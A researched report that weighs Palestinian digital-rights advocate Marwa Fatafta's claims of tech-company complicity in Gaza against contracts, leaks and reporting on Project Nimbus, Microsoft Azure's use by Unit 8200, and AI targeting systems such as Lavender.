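# Marwa Fatafta on Project Nimbus and technology companies' work for the Israeli military

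## Who Marwa Fatafta is and what she argues

Marwa Fatafta is a Palestinian writer and policy analyst who works on digital rights, including surveillance, censorship and internet access. She directs policy and advocacy for the Middle East and North Africa at Access Now, an international digital rights organisation. Since spring 2024 she has argued that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and other technology companies share responsibility for Israeli war crimes in Gaza because they supply the Israeli military with cloud services and artificial intelligence. Cloud services are storage, computing power and software, including AI tools, that customers rent from a company's data centres. Israel denies committing war crimes, and Google and Microsoft have disputed parts of the accusation against them.

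Fatafta comes from a village near Hebron in the West Bank, as she told the technology podcast Computer Says Maybe before a live audience in Mexico City in June 2025. She works from Berlin. She holds master's degrees from Syracuse University, where she was a Fulbright scholar, and from the University of Duisburg-Essen. Her Access Now staff page, *Marwa Fatafta*, still listed her as MENA Policy and Advocacy Director in December 2026. She previously advised the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International on the region, according to the think tank New America's profile, *Marwa Fatafta*. She is also a policy analyst at Al-Shabaka, a Palestinian policy network, and has sat on the advisory board of 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights organisation. She writes as an advocate, and journalists gathered most of the evidence she cites.

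### Project Nimbus and the targeting systems

Project Nimbus is a $1.2 billion contract that Google and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, signed with Israel in 2021. Breese (2026) writes in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that under the contract the two companies build data centres in Israel and provide cloud storage to public bodies. Access Now, in an October 2024 article, says that the services also include AI and machine learning, and that the customers include the military. The AI tools it names include face detection, object tracking and software that estimates the emotion in a picture, a voice or a text. Breese quotes Google's standing reply that the contract is not aimed at secret or highly sensitive military work to do with weapons or spying. Microsoft is not part of Nimbus, but it sells the Israeli military its own cloud platform, Azure,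 under separate agreements.

Fatafta's other subject is the software that reportedly proposes targets for the Israeli military. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) says the military reportedly uses AI and surveillance tools to help decide whom or what to attack in Gaza, and when. Most of the detail comes from +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet that interviewed soldiers, and Access Now's *Artificial Genocidal Intelligence*, published in May 2024, repeats it. A system called The Gospel proposes buildings to attack, while one called Lavender proposes people. Lavender searches surveillance data for residents whose communications and habits resemble those of known Hamas members, and it scores each one. A third system, Where's Daddy?, tracks the people on the list and signals when they enter the family home, which is then bombed.

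By this account, Lavender was wrong about a person's link to Hamas in roughly one case in ten. Its training data included civilian employees of Gaza's Hamas government, so it also flagged police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives and people who shared a militant's name. Soldiers said the only compulsory check before a strike was that the target was male, which took about 20 seconds. The Israeli military disputed the story when it appeared, saying that it has no AI system that identifies militants, that such databases only help its analysts, and that the analysts must examine each target independently.

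In *AI for War*, her policy brief for Al-Shabaka, Fatafta (2025) concludes from the 20-second check that every Palestinian male, child or adult, became a legitimate target. The reporting supports the narrower but still alarming claim that soldiers applied that check to people the software had already picked out.

### From surveillance to shared responsibility

Fatafta treats surveillance as the first stage of targeting and refuses to discuss the two separately. A power that wants to control a population for decades, she said in Mexico City, needs people to feel that it watches them constantly and knows the small details of their lives. Israel has therefore collected a great deal of data about Palestinians, including their intercepted calls, faces, movements and contacts. In her view, no law effectively protects them from this. When war came, Israel used the same records to make target lists,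 since a system like Lavender needs such data to score people.

Records on that scale need storage and processing, which the companies provide. Fatafta says the military's own servers could not hold what it had gathered, so it turned to Amazon for more storage. She also points to the landing zone that Google gave the defence ministry, which is the ministry's own secured entry point into Google's cloud, and to the millions of recorded phone calls on Microsoft's servers. In line with her account, The Guardian later reported that the military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud for facial recognition, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition* (November 2026).

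Storing data for the military is different from helping it choose targets, and Fatafta's argument is most open to challenge on this point. She didn't address it in Mexico City, where she said that "regardless of how exactly those services are being used", the military's demand for them had soared in the first months of the war. That demand shows that the military relied on commercial clouds, but not which strikes depended on them. In her brief for Al-Shabaka, Fatafta concedes that many technical details of the targeting systems remain classified, but finds "ample credible evidence" that the systems depend on infrastructure from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir, an American data analytics company. In *Know your customer*, a statement from a year earlier that quotes Fatafta, her employer, Access Now, had written only that the companies' tools "possibly" supported The Gospel and Lavender.

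The intercepted calls are the most direct link between a company's services and the bombing. Journalists reported that the military stored the calls on Microsoft's Azure and used them to choose bombing targets, among other things. Microsoft had said in May 2025 that it had found no evidence of its technology being used to target or harm people in Gaza. That September, it disabled some services to a unit of the defence ministry.

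Fatafta bases the suppliers' duties mostly on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding standard that the companies say they follow. Under the principles, a company should identify the harm its business may contribute to and prevent or repair it, a process known as human rights due diligence. In armed conflict it should do this more thoroughly, which is called heightened due diligence. On this view, a seller has these duties even if it doesn't know about any particular strike. Fatafta told Computer Says Maybe in June 2026 that a company selling to a defence ministry engaged in genocide knows the risk of abuse is high and must make sure its product plays no part, "irrespective of what the technology is". That would cover a spreadsheet as well as a face-matching tool.

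Complicity has a narrower meaning in law, where it is knowingly helping another party commit a wrong. Access Now's October 2024 article cites a legal opinion, commissioned by the human rights group Al-Haq and the research organisation SOMO, that a company can be complicit without wanting the harm if it takes part deliberately and can foresee the effects. Whether a cloud provider meets that test depends on what it knew and when. Fatafta admits that a trial is far off. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, covers individuals but not companies, and her brief lists evidence, intent and jurisdiction as obstacles to prosecuting executives.

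She also thinks political sympathy plays a part in the companies' work, alongside profit, and said in Mexico City that what happened was not "accidental misuse". Her best example is Palantir, whose chief executive openly backed Israel in the first weeks of the war. The brief's evidence of Microsoft's motive is much weaker, consisting of long-standing ties to Israel and a compliment from Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister.

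She usually describes what the companies assist as genocide. Israel rejects that charge and says it is fighting Hamas in self-defence after the attack of 7 October 2023. South Africa brought the question to the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states, in December 2023. In January 2024 the court found that Palestinians in Gaza have plausible rights to protection from genocide, and that those rights were at real and imminent risk of irreparable damage. This interim order did not decide whether Israel is committing genocide, which only a final judgment can settle. Access Now's October 2024 article first reports the finding accurately but later uses the phrase "the plausible risk of genocide", which is looser than the court's wording.

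Fatafta also often cites two rulings that don't concern genocide. In July 2024, the International Court of Justice held in an advisory opinion that Israel's occupation of Palestinian territory was unlawful. In November 2024, the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Netanyahu and his former defence minister Yoav Gallant over alleged war crimes and crimes against humanity, including starvation as a method of warfare.

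### Ordinary software as the danger

The May 2024 article, which Access Now lists on Fatafta's author page, criticises the tendency in public debate to picture military AI as "killer robots", weapons that select and attack targets with nobody in control. It calls this a distraction from "much more mundane" surveillance systems already at work in Gaza, though it also describes remote-controlled quadcopters with guns and automated turrets along the Gaza border. Its main comparison is with predictive policing, software that tells police who is likely to offend or where to patrol. Such software cannot observe future crime, so it relies on stand-ins such as past arrests. On this reading, Lavender has the same defect. Hamas membership is hard to verify even for a person, and there is no robust way to test how often Lavender identifies it correctly.

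Google Photos is perhaps the clearest example of a mundane tool. The New York Times reported that Israeli officers uploaded a database of known people to the consumer photo service and used its search function to pick out faces in Gaza. In November 2023, soldiers at a checkpoint detained the Palestinian poet Mosab Abu Toha as he fled south with his family, after this facial recognition system reportedly misidentified him. He says interrogators beat him before he was released without explanation.

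By 2026 Fatafta was applying the same point to language models. She told Computer Says Maybe that international discussion seems to draw the line at lethal autonomous weapons, which leaves out software sold as office help. As an example, she said that Israel used Azure and its AI tools to store, transcribe and translate intercepted Palestinian calls, and that the results went into its targeting systems. She doubts that such tools handle Arabic well, let alone the dialect of Gaza, and recalled that translation software elsewhere had turned "martyr" into "terrorist".

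Fatafta also holds that neither a more accurate model nor a human reviewer can make it lawful to use AI in the chain from finding a target to striking it, because the AI is there to speed up killing. This is the more radical half of her position, and it doesn't follow from the error rates. Someone could accept every figure about Lavender and still think a slower system with real checks would be lawful. Her answer is based on dignity. In the May 2024 article, she objects to reducing people to data points, whether the system fails or works as intended.

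She expects the practice to spread. "Whatever technology Israel employs in Gaza will not stay there," she told Branca in *Marwa Fatafta*, an interview in the Italian newspaper *il manifesto*. She argues that Israel tests products on Palestinians and that foreign buyers then treat their use in battle as a recommendation. In Mexico City she said the exports turn up in surveillance at borders and airports, and in attacks on journalists and human rights defenders. No foreign buyer for Lavender is named in the interview. Her later argument is more about American suppliers than Israeli exporters. In 2026 she said some Google workers saw Nimbus as a trial run for selling to other national security customers, and Google afterwards loosened its AI principles.

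### How the charge hardened

Early in the war, Fatafta focused on social media and communications networks rather than cloud contracts. In an October 2023 statement in Scoop's *Physical and digital ceasefire in Gaza*, she accused social media platforms of silencing Palestinians while allowing disinformation and hate. On a panel late that year, summarised in DAIR's *#NoTechForApartheid*, she spoke about internet shutdowns and the bombing of telephone and data networks.

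The reports on Lavender changed her subject. On 5 May 2024 *il manifesto* published an interview in which she said that Big Tech was "gambling with the very serious risk of making itself complicit in genocide" and that Google and Amazon were "profiting from death". Four days later the Access Now article said, more cautiously, that companies "risk being complicit" in alleged atrocity crimes by continuing to serve Israel's government. On 16 May Access Now sent Google's chief executive an open letter, reported in Scoop's *Hey Google*, that asked the company to clarify its involvement.

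The October 2024 article, also on Access Now's list of her work, still refers to "possible complicity". Six weeks later, on the day of the arrest warrants, she said that technology companies had abandoned their human rights responsibilities "to cash in from war".

The larger shift came in the autumn of 2025, after The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence and surveillance unit, stored intercepted calls on Microsoft's Azure. Access Now, 7amleh and four other groups wrote to Microsoft on 26 September and published the letter on 10 October, according to 7amleh's *Human Rights Organizations Call for Accountability and Transparency* (2025). In Access Now's *Human rights groups demand answers from Microsoft*, Fatafta no longer mentions risk and says Microsoft "has helped erect a brutal architecture of surveillance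 and control".

Her Al-Shabaka brief followed on 26 October and widened the accusation to the whole group of companies. She writes that they are "actively facilitating and aiding" surveillance, targeting and other acts that violate international law. She now makes the factual claim without qualification, but the introduction still hedges on the legal question, referring to "potential complicity". The strongest new evidence that autumn concerned Microsoft. Fatafta overstates what happened when she describes the company as "admitting that its technology was complicit". Microsoft acknowledged a breach of its terms of service, which she characterises as complicity.

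In 2026 her tone towards Microsoft softened for a while. Access Now's *Microsoft*, a statement of 18 May, quotes her calling the company's review "a commendable step" but incomplete until Microsoft publishes the findings. Early in June Microsoft promised stronger human rights oversight, Davies and Abraham (2026) reported in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*. Later that month more than 200 people and organisations signed Access Now's *Joint statement on AI in warfare*, which Fatafta helped to shape and which covers much more than Israel. Discussing it on Computer Says Maybe, she described Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir as "possibly" complicit in genocide, and said it was only a matter of time before affected communities sued technology companies.

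## What contracts and company papers show about Project Nimbus

Google has described Project Nimbus in much the same words since at least April 2024. Its spokespeople say the contract covers workloads (computing tasks) that Israeli government ministries run on Google's commercial cloud, and that the ministries agree to follow the company's terms of service and acceptable use policy. They also say the contract is "not directed at highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads" related to weapons or spying.

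Israel has openly counted the military among Nimbus's customers. Its finance ministry announced in 2021 that Nimbus would serve "the government, the defense establishment and others", according to The Intercept's *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon*. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told Bloomberg only that the finance ministry had put the project out to tender. That was accurate but incomplete, because the Israeli agency's description, quoted by KQED, names the defence ministry and the military among the partners. In April 2024 a Google spokesperson gave finance, healthcare, transportation and education as examples of the ministries involved. The phrase "not directed at" describes only the contract's purpose and doesn't rule out any particular use.

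### The tender and the adjusted terms

In May 2024 The Intercept reported on a 63-page procurement document that the Israeli government first published in 2021 and last updated in October 2023. An appendix lists public bodies and companies that must buy their cloud services from the winning bidders, Google and Amazon. The list includes the Bank of Israel, the airports authority and the Settlement Division, which works to expand Israeli settlements in the West Bank. It also includes two state-owned arms makers, Israel Aerospace Industries and Rafael, whose drones and missiles Israel has used in Gaza.

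No one on the list has to use cloud services, but those who need them must use Google or Amazon unless two government committees grant an exemption. The document does not specify which services the arms makers need or which of the two companies supplies them. Rafael said in June 2023 that it was moving some "unclassified" work to Amazon. The list ties the two companies to the arms industry but does not show that they help to build weapons, since a missile manufacturer could use cloud services for payroll. When asked how this fitted its public position, Google repeated that position and said it would not design or deploy AI as weapons or for mass surveillance. Amazon declined to comment.

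The tender papers are stronger evidence against the claim that Google's rules govern the contract. The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (December 2024) quoted a passage under which the cloud services are governed only by "Adjusted Terms of Service", which Israel produced by altering the suppliers' standard agreements. Another passage allows the government to "make any use of any service" in a supplier's catalogue. A separate document on the Nimbus marketplace, where Israeli agencies get other firms' software, rules out restrictions of any kind, including rules on permitted use.

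Google's ordinary terms forbid uses that can cause death or serious injury, or that violate other people's legal rights. The finance ministry treats the adjusted terms as confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether they keep any of these prohibitions.

The Intercept also saw an email that a Google lawyer, Edward du Boulay, sent to executives on 10 December 2020, before Google won the contract. He warned that the company would have to accept "a non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government". He wrote that Israel could change the contract unilaterally and that Google would have "almost no ability to sue" for damages if Israel breached the rules on permitted uses. Yet in October 2024 Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, assured employees that everything on its public cloud was subject to its acceptable use policy and terms of service. When The Intercept asked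 about the contradiction, a spokesperson replied that "nothing has changed" and would not discuss the adjusted terms. EFF, an American digital rights group, says Google has declined to resolve these contradictions publicly.

### Google's assessment before the deal

Google's lawyers, policy staff and outside consultants assessed the risks of the contract about four months before the company announced it in May 2021. The New York Times was the first to report on their files in December 2024, and Deccan Herald's *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations* reprints its article. In May 2025, The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* covered more of the confidential assessment and a second internal report that Google staff wrote after the company won the bid.

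In the files, Google estimated that a data centre built for Israel could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, including sales to banks and to private companies such as the drug maker Teva. It expected $1.26 billion over seven years from the Nimbus deal itself. The largest share, an estimated $525 million, would come from the defence ministry, and $208 million would come from the rest of the central government. The money Google actually received may differ, but its expectation that the defence ministry would be its main Nimbus customer is hard to reconcile with a list of examples that runs from finance to education.

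The assessment also included a warning that Google's cloud might contribute to human rights abuses or be connected with them, with Israel's conduct in the West Bank as an example, and a recommendation that Google seek further assurances from Israel to prevent this. The Intercept could not establish whether Israel ever gave any.

Google would have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used the services. It could not restrict the kinds of information or services that the government moved to the cloud, and the assessment expressly included the defence ministry and the Israeli Security Agency (Shin Bet). Customers could use the services for any purpose that did not violate the law applicable to them, which meant Israeli law because the contract would fall under Israel's exclusive jurisdiction.

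Google had hired Business for Social Responsibility, a human rights consultancy, to vet the deal. The consultants advised it to withhold machine learning and AI tools from the Israeli military and other sensitive customers, as it had done in some other countries, but Google did not follow this advice. They also wanted the contract to include Google's AI principles, which then ruled out weapons and surveillance, but the Israeli government did not add the principles. By 2022, The Intercept had reported that Google's full set of cloud AI tools was available to Israeli state customers, including the defence ministry. Google told The New York Times that it follows a consistent process for reviewing public contracts, including their compliance with its AI principles.

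According to the internal reports, Nimbus covers unclassified work for the defence ministry and Shin Bet, while classified work falls under a separate contract code-named Natrolite. Google did not respond when The Intercept asked about its part in Natrolite. If this division held, Google's public description of Nimbus could be narrowly accurate, because Nimbus would exclude classified work. But unclassified work isn't necessarily civilian, and the public description doesn't disclose the second contract.

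### The landing zone and the cleared team

Fatafta relies on two further documents to argue that Google's relationship with the military goes beyond an ordinary sale. One is a draft contract dated 27 March 2024, nearly six months into the war, which TIME's *Google Contract Shows Deal With Israel Defense Ministry* revealed that April. The defence ministry already had a landing zone in Google's cloud and wanted to give "multiple units" access to it and to automation tools. Google would advise on the design and help with the set-up for a year, for more than $1 million after a 15% discount under Nimbus.

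In her brief for Al-Shabaka, Fatafta writes that Google deepened its ties with Israel's defence ministry by "signing a new contract to build" a landing zone. The contract was for expanding an existing landing zone, and the copy TIME saw was unsigned, although a Google employee had commented that the parties would sign it offline because it was "an Israel/Nimbus deal". Fatafta is still right that Google was negotiating closer work with the ministry during the war. The Jerusalem Post cites other documents, which The Washington Post obtained, about a Google employee who, from the first weeks of the war, pushed through the ministry's requests for more access to AI. The draft contract does not specify any military use, and TIME wrote that there was no evidence that Google's cloud was being used for targeting.

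The other document, Google's pre-deal assessment, describes a "Classified Team" of Israeli nationals within the company who hold security clearances. According to The Intercept, the team's job is to receive information from Israel that it cannot share with the rest of Google. Its members would join government security agencies for specialised training and "joint drills and scenarios tailored to specific threats". When the assessment was written, Google's cloud business did not offer this arrangement for sharing sensitive information to any other country.

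Fatafta reports most of this correctly, but where the assessment has the team "participate in" the training, she has the team "deliver" it, which would make Google the instructor of Israel's security agencies. The published passages don't specify the threats. The drills could be about protecting the data centres from attack, which a government would want from any company that held its records. Because of the team, some Google employees may know things about Israel's use of the cloud that their own managers cannot ask them about.

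### The bar on suspension and the coded payments

In October 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call published the most detailed account of the contract so far. The Guardian had obtained leaked finance ministry papers, including a finalised version of the contract, and the reporters spoke to people familiar with the negotiations. +972's article, which The Wire republished, describes two demands Israel made of both companies.

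The first demand was that Google and Amazon must not suspend or restrict Israel's use of their services, even if Israel breaks their terms of service or the companies change their policies. A company that did so would face heavy financial penalties and legal action for breach of contract. Israeli officials had worried that employees, shareholders or European courts might push the companies to withdraw. By the finance ministry's analysis, Israel may use any service as it likes provided that it doesn't break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. According to a government memo written some months after the signing, the suppliers had agreed to "subordinate" their own terms to the contract. Google and Amazon reportedly won the work over Microsoft partly because they were willing to accept such conditions. Microsoft was still free to cut off some services to the defence ministry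 in September 2025.

The New York Times article in Deccan Herald differs from the October 2025 account. According to the Google files it describes, Israel told Google during negotiations that the company could suspend customers who violated its terms of service or acceptable use policy. It is unlikely that the accounts differ only because Google can cut off a single agency but not the whole government. The leaked Israeli papers show that officials specifically wanted to stop the companies from deciding that "a certain customer" was harming them and ending its service. The October 2025 account deserves more weight because it draws on a finalised contract rather than on Google's record of the talks. It also matches what a finance ministry lawyer told reporters in 2021, that the tender requirements did not allow the companies to end their service. However, neither the companies nor Israel has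 published the clause, and Google declined to say which of Israel's demands it had accepted.

The second demand concerned foreign courts and law enforcement agencies, which might order Google or Amazon to hand over Israeli data and forbid the company to tell its customer. The contract reportedly requires the company to signal the disclosure anyway, through small payments to the Israeli government called "special compensation". The company must pay within 24 hours of handing over the data, and the amount identifies the country by its international dialling code, with zeros added to make four digits. The payment would be 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1) and 3,900 shekels for Italy (+39). If the company concludes that the order forbids even this signal, it must pay 100,000 shekels (about $30,000), which reveals that a foreign authority has the data but not which one.

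Several former US prosecutors told The Guardian that the arrangement was highly unusual and could break a company's duty to keep an order secret. Other experts thought it might satisfy the letter of the law but not its spirit. Israeli officials had noted that their demands "might collide" with US law.

Both companies deny wrongdoing. Amazon said it has no processes in place "to circumvent our confidentiality obligations on lawfully binding orders". Google called it "categorically wrong" that it would evade its legal obligations in the United States or anywhere else, and said it was false to imply that it had been involved in illegal activity. Israel's finance ministry called the suggestion that it compels companies to break the law "baseless". These denials address whether the companies would break the law, but not whether the clause is in the contract. Neither company answered when asked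 whether it had ever used the code, and the reporters described no actual payment. Google's internal reports make it more plausible that Israel asked for a clause like this. Its staff had written that the deal required Google to "Reject, Appeal, and Resist" foreign requests for data and might put the company in breach of international legal orders.

### What Google knew

Legal complicity depends heavily on knowledge, and the documents are strong evidence against Google on that point. The company identified a risk of human rights violations before it signed, and it knew that it would struggle to detect or stop them. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer who reviewed portions of the files, said this ran against "the whole idea of due diligence", according to Asser Institute's *[Interview] Google skips due diligence for cloud services to Israel* (2025). But Google's risk assessment dates from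 early 2021 and uses the West Bank as its example. It shows that the company was aware of a general risk there, but not that it knew, in late 2023, that a particular unit was using a particular tool to choose targets in Gaza.

Google also weakened its own defence by accepting limited visibility, because a company that cannot see what its customer runs is poorly placed to assure the public that none of it is sensitive military work. Amazon was more consistent in November 2026, when it responded to the report about photographs of Palestinians on its servers. It said it had no "visibility" into what customers run in its cloud, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*. The evidence for that upload came from leaked military documents and military sources, because a supply contract records only what a customer may do.

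The papers therefore support Fatafta's claims that Google has a military customer, is unusually close to Israel's security agencies and has weak control over the product, but not her claim that Lavender and The Gospel depend on Google's cloud.

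## What leaks, witnesses and Microsoft's review show about military use

Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, who commanded the Israeli military's central computing unit, told a conference near Tel Aviv on 10 July 2024 that its systems had become overloaded when the ground invasion of Gaza began. The military switched on its spare servers and set up another data centre. When that wasn't enough, it bought storage, processing power and AI services from commercial providers, which she credited with "very significant operational effectiveness" in Gaza. Her slides carried the logos of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. +972 Magazine and Local Call obtained a recording and described the speech as the military's first public confirmation that it was using such services in the war. Responsible Statecraft reprinted their article as *IDF using Amazon cloud to store intel on 'everyone' in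 Gaza*.

Dembinsky did not specify what each company supplied or what soldiers did with it. Most of what outsiders know comes from leaked files and anonymous witnesses, and these sources have revealed far more about Microsoft than about Amazon or Google.

### The growth in Microsoft's sales

Fatafta's brief for Al-Shabaka uses five figures from two investigations published early in 2025 to show how heavily the military relied on Azure. In January, +972, Local Call and The Guardian reported on leaked commercial records from the defence ministry and files from Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary. Seven people in the ministry, the army and the arms industry confirmed that the army had come to depend more on civilian clouds for its operations in Gaza, according to +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft*.

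In the Associated Press (AP) article *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, published in February, Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025) reported on internal company data. They and their colleagues also interviewed six current or former members of the Israeli army and more than a dozen technology employees, according to a longer version in the Irish Examiner, *US-made AI empowers Israel's warfare*.

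| Figure in Fatafta's brief | What it measures | Baseline | Original report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% rise | Average monthly use of Azure storage in the first six months of the war | The four months before the war | +972 Magazine |
| 64-fold rise | Monthly use of Azure's AI services by March 2024 | The month before the war | +972 Magazine |
| Nearly 200-fold rise | Use of Microsoft and OpenAI's AI in March 2024 | Before the week leading up to 7 October 2023 | Mednick and colleagues |
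| More than 13 petabytes | Data on Microsoft's servers in July 2024 (13.6 petabytes) | About half as much before the attack | Mednick and colleagues |
| 19,000 hours | Engineering support bought for $10 million between October 2023 and June 2024 | None given | +972 Magazine |

Fatafta repeats the numbers correctly but leaves out some of their limits. She writes that the military's "average monthly use" of Azure rose by 60%, but this figure covers only storage. The size of the increase also depends heavily on the baseline. Storage use grew by more than 155% between June 2023 and April 2024, according to Daily Sabah's *Microsoft's Israel ties during Gaza massacres exposed in leaked files*.

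The 64-fold and 200-fold figures both describe AI use in March 2024, so they probably measure much the same growth. Neither gives an absolute amount, and the growth may have started from very little, because the army had only begun buying GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, in August 2023. About half of the AI services the army bought in the first year of the war were for translation, and about a quarter were for GPT-4.

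These are mostly records of purchases, which don't show what each unit did with the services. An Israeli intelligence officer who worked with the systems told AP that the military used Azure to compile, transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages. He could search the text for a conversation between two people, or for someone giving directions, and then compare the results with the military's own targeting systems to find a location. An intelligence officer also told AP that faulty machine translation from Arabic into Hebrew had caused targeting mistakes, though the article doesn't attribute them to a Microsoft product.

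Microsoft did not respond to +972 and declined to comment to AP. The Israeli military declined to comment to +972. It told AP that its AI tools produce more targets faster, "but not at the expense of accuracy", and that an Arabic-speaking officer must review any translated call used to identify a target.

### Unit 8200's archive of calls

In August 2025, the same three outlets reported that Unit 8200 was keeping recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. They had interviewed 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources, and The Guardian had obtained internal Microsoft documents. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects. In late 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and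 won his support for a separate area within Azure, where the unit could store the calls of almost anyone.

Several sources said the project's goal was "a million calls an hour". The leaked documents suggest that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, with smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. That is enough space for about 200 million hours of audio, but the reporters could not tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200.

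Three Israeli intelligence sources said the military had used the archive to plan deadly airstrikes in Gaza. Unlike the sales figures, this is direct testimony about use, although the article doesn't connect the archive to any particular strike. An officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, it looked in the archive for an excuse. Other sources said the project had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks.

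Microsoft replied that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians or collection of their calls. It said its work with Unit 8200 concerned cybersecurity, and that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the meeting. Internal summaries of that meeting do not mention Palestinians. But the unit had told Microsoft it planned to move up to 70% of its data, including secret and top secret material, to Azure. One intelligence source said managers at the Israeli subsidiary knew the files were audio and the unit had run out of space, so "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". Headquarters may not have known whose calls the files contained, but it should have expected a signals intelligence agency to store intercepted communications.

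The Israeli military first said that its agreements with companies are legally supervised. After publication, it denied that Microsoft was helping or had helped it store or process data. The denial is hard to believe, because Microsoft had acknowledged three months earlier that it sold cloud and AI services to the defence ministry.

### What Microsoft's reviews found

Microsoft (2025) made that acknowledgement in a statement on 15 May, in which it also said it had found "no evidence to date" that its Azure and AI technologies had been used to target or harm people in Gaza. The company had reviewed documents and interviewed dozens of employees, and an outside firm had done further fact-finding. Microsoft said it could not see software that customers run on their own servers, or the ministry's work on other companies' clouds, so its conclusion covered only part of the military's use of its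 products.

After the reports about the call archive, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave employees the interim findings in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025). He wrote that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of The Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled some storage and AI services for one unit of the ministry. Smith implied, but didn't state, that the unit had broken the ban on mass surveillance in Microsoft's terms. Fatafta goes slightly beyond his letter when she writes that the review "confirmed" the prohibited use.

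Smith also wrote that the investigators had not looked at the stored files because Microsoft does not open customers' content in this kind of investigation, and customers must be able to rely on its promise of privacy. Hospitals and newspapers that keep files on Azure depend on the same promise. Smith presented this as a commitment, not a technical limit. Because the investigators did not open the files, Microsoft could establish how much storage the ministry used, where it was and which AI tools the ministry used with it, but not what the files contained.

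That does not explain why the first review missed what the second one found. Covington worked from Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and at least some of this was presumably in the company's files in May. The difference was that The Guardian had made specific allegations by the time of the second review, and Smith thanked the newspaper for information Microsoft could not have obtained itself.

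Microsoft announced the end of the inquiry on 4 June 2026. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* devotes only a few sentences to Covington's factual findings, which had not changed since September. The company had promised in August 2025 to publish those findings, but the summary does not name the unit, list the disabled services or address whether officers used the calls to plan airstrikes. It neither repeats nor withdraws the earlier statement about finding no evidence of harm. Most of the new material concerns prevention. Microsoft promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, closer oversight of employees' security clearances in some countries and further reviews when circumstances change. It had also opened a channel for employees to report concerns anonymously.

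A separate inquiry into Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary may have gone further. In May 2026, the Israeli business newspaper Globes reported that the subsidiary's head, Alon Haimovich, was leaving after investigators from headquarters examined its work with the defence ministry. According to *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, they looked at military units besides Unit 8200 and at whether local managers had concealed how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Several governance managers also left. Microsoft declined to respond to Globes and referred it to an earlier announcement. Microsoft's *Israel Subsidiary Leadership Changes* (2026) praises Haimovich's record and describes his next step as a new career in technology and AI.

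The cut-off probably did little to limit the surveillance. An Israeli security official told AP that it would cause "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*. Microsoft would not explain how it would stop the military from moving the work to another of its hundreds of Azure subscriptions.

The Guardian reported that the data appeared to have left the Netherlands soon after the August article and that Unit 8200 planned to transfer it to Amazon, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026). Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud* includes an allegation that Microsoft helped move it from Europe to Israel. Microsoft's summary mentions only public reports of a planned transfer to a competitor. None of these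 accounts confirms that the calls reached Amazon.

### Amazon's server farm and Fatafta's wording

Amazon had been storing other military intelligence for years. The August 2024 article by +972 and Local Call, which began with Dembinsky's speech, drew on seven Israeli intelligence officials and on sources in the defence ministry, the arms industry and the cloud companies. Three intelligence sources said Amazon provided the Military Intelligence Directorate with a server farm, which held surveillance data on almost everyone in Gaza. One person described working with two screens, one connected to the military's systems and the other to Amazon's cloud, and placing "orders from Amazon" for information.

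The military replied that it had not moved classified information or attack systems from its internal cloud to the companies' public clouds. The witnesses agreed that most intelligence on Palestinian fighters stayed on military computers, and said the material on Amazon's servers was "negligible" in operational terms by comparison. But three people who had taken part in attacks said soldiers had sometimes used the Amazon material for "supplementary information" before airstrikes on suspected militants, some of which killed many civilians. The reporters wrote that the stored information had helped "on rare occasions" to confirm strikes.

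Fatafta writes in her brief that Amazon reportedly supplied "direct assistance in verifying targets for airstrikes" as well as cloud infrastructure. She omits that such cases were rare, and she presents the assistance as separate from the infrastructure. In the original account, soldiers used that infrastructure to help verify targets by looking up information they had stored on Amazon's servers, and no witness said that Amazon's employees checked a target.

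One of the witnesses' examples shows that the same data could also inform a decision against a strike. The military had located a senior Hamas commander in a large building full of displaced and sick people, and an intelligence source used Amazon's cloud to find out who else was inside. Israeli commanders called off the attack, partly because they didn't know exactly where he was and partly because they feared for Israel's image. Fatafta could have written that information on Amazon's servers contributed to some strikes that killed civilians. That claim is serious enough, and three witnesses support it.

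### Face recognition with Amazon and Google tools

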